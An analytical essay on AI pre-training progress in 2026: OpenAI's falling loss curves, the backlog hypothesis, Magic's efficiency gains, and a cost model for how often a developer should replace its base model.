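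gw, a LessWrong user, starts from a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman described Spud, the code name of a base model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to METR's turning point. During those two years OpenAI had also built up more computing power than its released base models used. Once the pre-training problems were solved, the company could apply the saved-up methods and the unused compute together. gw reads OpenAI's chart as implying that the next base, behind GPT-6.2 Astra, followed five to six months later. Since outsiders usually put the largest runs at three to four months, there was time for one run after the other.

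At the rates used earlier, such a backlog could amount to about 117 times more effective compute after two years. Methods that improve threefold a year would become 9 times better, and compute that grows 3.6-fold a year without longer runs would increase 13-fold. The combined gain is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 makes this explanation more plausible. If GPT-5.5 only reached the level of GPT-4.5, the first part of the 2026 acceleration returned OpenAI to a quality it had already achieved, presumably in a model it could afford to train with RL and sell. The later fall, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model beyond it, was new progress. A backlog explains that progress less easily, unless OpenAI needed several steps to bring its unused compute into use.

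gw calls the backlog the explanation to beat, not an established fact, and the case rests on a second-hand remark and a reading of chart labels. It does make a prediction. A backlog runs out, so the losses should fall more slowly in 2027. Pachocki expects something quite different, an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training that could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### Better bases without a jump in capability

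The sharp break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in broader measures of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note of 5 December 2026 suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch. Loss measures a model's immediate prediction of the next token, while capability tests usually let the model reason at length before answering. A model with a mediocre base could therefore do well on the tests if RL had trained it to use that reasoning well. METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

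Capability scores can change a lot while loss stays the same, as they did between GPT-4o and o3. Progress could also have stayed on trend because gains from RL slowed just as the base models began to improve. In that case, the steady trend in capability scores since early 2026 would hide a shift from extending old base models to replacing them.

Anthropic's progress may have come from the same two sources in a different order. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both speedups and reached Anthropic later. If so, each company got one lasting speedup from RL, and Anthropic's did not come from AI helping with AI research, which many people assume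 was the cause.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic responded to OpenAI by publishing its own pre-training loss over time, which also falls (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The two curves support the view that pre-training still improves models at both companies, but readers cannot safely compare their levels because the companies use different test text and divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses that loss does not depend on RL at all, so neither curve shows how much a developer gained by extending an old base model.

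### What a falling loss leaves open

Better base models could come from more chips, longer runs, better methods or better data, and the loss alone doesn't show which of these was responsible. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If newer models had a lower loss at the same compute, the improvement would have to come from methods or data. That chart would still not show how long the runs were, since developers can reach the same compute with more chips or more time.

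The effects of more compute and better methods can't always be separated, even in principle, because some methods, such as the transformer, help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but is worth four times the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who saw only the results could credit either the extra compute or the design.

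The measurement may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the same code took 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted it equally well would have an average loss per token about 11% higher, which would raise GPT-4's 0.91 to 1.01. An error of that size could hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but it couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed how it splits text again.

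Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely, though it notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test text is also OpenAI's own code, so a developer that put more code into its training mix would lower its loss on the test set without improving as much elsewhere.

A flat loss also doesn't prove that a developer kept the same base, because the developer may have trained a new, smaller one that predicts text equally well and costs less to run. The claim that GPT-4o and its successors share a base comes from Kourabi and Patel's reporting, and the similar losses are only consistent with it.

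### How much methods alone can do

A small company has shown that a base model can improve greatly without a longer run or a larger cluster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. The run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half as much as GPT-3 in 2020, and cost about half a million dollars. Magic then trained a version with ten times as much compute for about $4 million. The company calculates that an equally good model would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's method.

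Magic measured loss per byte of text instead of per token, in bits, so that it could fairly compare models that split text into different tokens. The size of Magic's advantage depends on the text and the model it is compared with. On private code, Magic needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On written-out solutions to mathematics problems, it needed 127 times less than DeepSeek but 15 times less than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The company's main claim is therefore the more modest "over tenfold".

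The improvement came from dozens of small changes Magic made to the network design, training objective, optimizer and data. Magic tested each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and kept it if the trend suggested that it would still help in a large run. Many tricks that improved tiny models failed this test.

Magic's full-size runs even shrank as the models got better.

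| Generation | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain over the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | early 2026 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9-fold |
| V4 | July 2026 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 11-fold |
| V5 | September 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 24-fold |

Much of this was catching up, since Magic's method in late 2024 was about 24 times less efficient than the one NVIDIA later used for Nemotron 3, and Magic's early large runs kept failing. Some of the lead also comes from Magic's choice of subjects. It wants a model for coding and AI research, so it gives less weight to local news, sport and facts about notable people. The comparison also excludes the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may have had similar methods already.

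Still, a tenfold gain is very large compared with what longer runs can offer. If longer runs add a factor of 1.4 a year, they would take almost seven years to match it. A developer that found such an improvement halfway through a nine-month run would usually do better to stop and start again.

Whether a developer could upgrade its old base model instead of training a new one depends partly on how much of the progress comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel (the podcaster) and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent of each other. It is easier to give an existing model better data than a better design.

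The result comes from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han doubt that it holds for large models. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, and a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that does not show up in measurements of efficiency at small scale. For a leading developer, more of the progress may therefore require a new base model than the figures of 12 and 3.7 imply.

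### When a new base is worth its cost

A developer with a working model can use its next few months of compute to do more RL on the old base or to train a new one. More RL improves the model sooner, but each round usually adds less. A new base doesn't help until the developer has finished pre-training and repeated the RL, but then it improves every model built on it. The gain is larger when the old base is older, because the new one incorporates all the improvements made since the old one was trained.

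A simple calculation shows how these pull against each other. Suppose that the best possible new base pulls ahead of the one in use by *r* capability points for every month that the old one ages. Suppose also that each replacement has a fixed cost *F*, covering the compute and the delay. It can be measured in point-months: a model that is two points worse than it could have been for five months costs ten point-months. If the developer replaces its base every *N* months, the shortfall grows from zero to *rN* and averages *rN*/2, while the cost of replacement averages *F*/*N* a month. The sum

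*F*/*N* + *rN*/2

is smallest when

*N* = √(2*F*/*r*)

| Lead gained by new bases | Best interval if a replacement costs 10 point-months | Best interval if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | 8.9 months | 17.9 months |
| 6 points a year | 6.3 months | 12.6 months |
| 12 points a year | 4.5 months | 8.9 months |
| 24 points a year | 3.2 months | 6.3 months |

This illustration uses made-up losses and assumes that the lead grows steadily, which it doesn't, but it helps in judging whether OpenAI chose to keep GPT-4o for so long. At six points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, an interval of 18 months is best only if each replacement loses the developer 81 point-months. That is about the same as giving up 20 points, nearly the whole gap between o3 and GPT-4o, for four months. At three points a year, it would still be about the same as giving up ten points for four months.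 A planned replacement should lose much less, because the developer can keep selling its current models in the meantime.

The risk of failure lengthens the best interval between new base models. If only one attempt in four succeeds, a replacement takes four times as much compute on average, and the best interval doubles. A developer that expects trouble with pre-training therefore has good reason to stay with its old base, so the choice to extend an old model can itself result from the risk of failure.

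Faster algorithmic progress shortens the time before a developer should replace its base model, but this interval is inversely proportional only to the square root of *r*. If new bases pull ahead four times as fast, the developer should replace its base twice as often. If the sevenfold speedup in the fall of OpenAI's losses carried over fully to capability, the interval would drop from 18 months to about seven, not far from the five to six months that gw infers for 2026. This agreement is weak evidence, however, because more frequent new bases are themselves one reason losses fell faster, and capability scores show no sevenfold change.

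Only progress that an old base can't use counts towards *r*, so better RL tasks and scoring don't by themselves make replacing the base more urgent. They do make it cheaper, because a developer pays for them once and can reuse them for every later model. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The developer can also use records of earlier attempts to train the next base.

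Magic's results suggest that developers who switch to a good new base model can quickly regain what RL had added to the old one. After a short RL run on mathematics, Magic's larger model solved 72% of a set of difficult competition problems. The finished DeepSeek V4 Pro, which presumably received far more RL, solved 65%. Magic's smaller model, with a tenth of the larger one's pre-training compute, solved 31%. These results cover only mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and long practical tasks may take more time to relearn.

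The choice also depends on how much RL a developer already does. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team spent about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. Such a developer can do ten times as much post-training with about 43% more total compute, which is probably a better use of compute than training a new base model. For a developer that already uses as much compute on RL as on pre-training, a new base would probably take much less compute than a tenfold increase in RL.

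### How long one base stays in use

GPT-4o's 18 months look unusually long. xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3, and most observers believe the two share a base model. OpenAI's last two new base models came five to six months apart, if gw is right. Magic completed three full-size generations between early 2026 and September.

These intervals can limit run length, though they don't measure it. A developer that wants a new base every six months, and puts most of its chips on one run at a time, can't spend nine months training one. It could overlap its runs, but each would then have fewer chips. The gain from better methods thus gives developers a reason to end runs well short of the limit. In the meantime, they continue training the current base with RL until the next one is ready.

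Safety rules could again lengthen the intervals between new base models. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer would not take its pre-training loss below an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of RL instead, and that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. An old base would then stay in use because its developer had agreed not to replace it, and its eventual replacement would start with the training methods accumulated during the wait.
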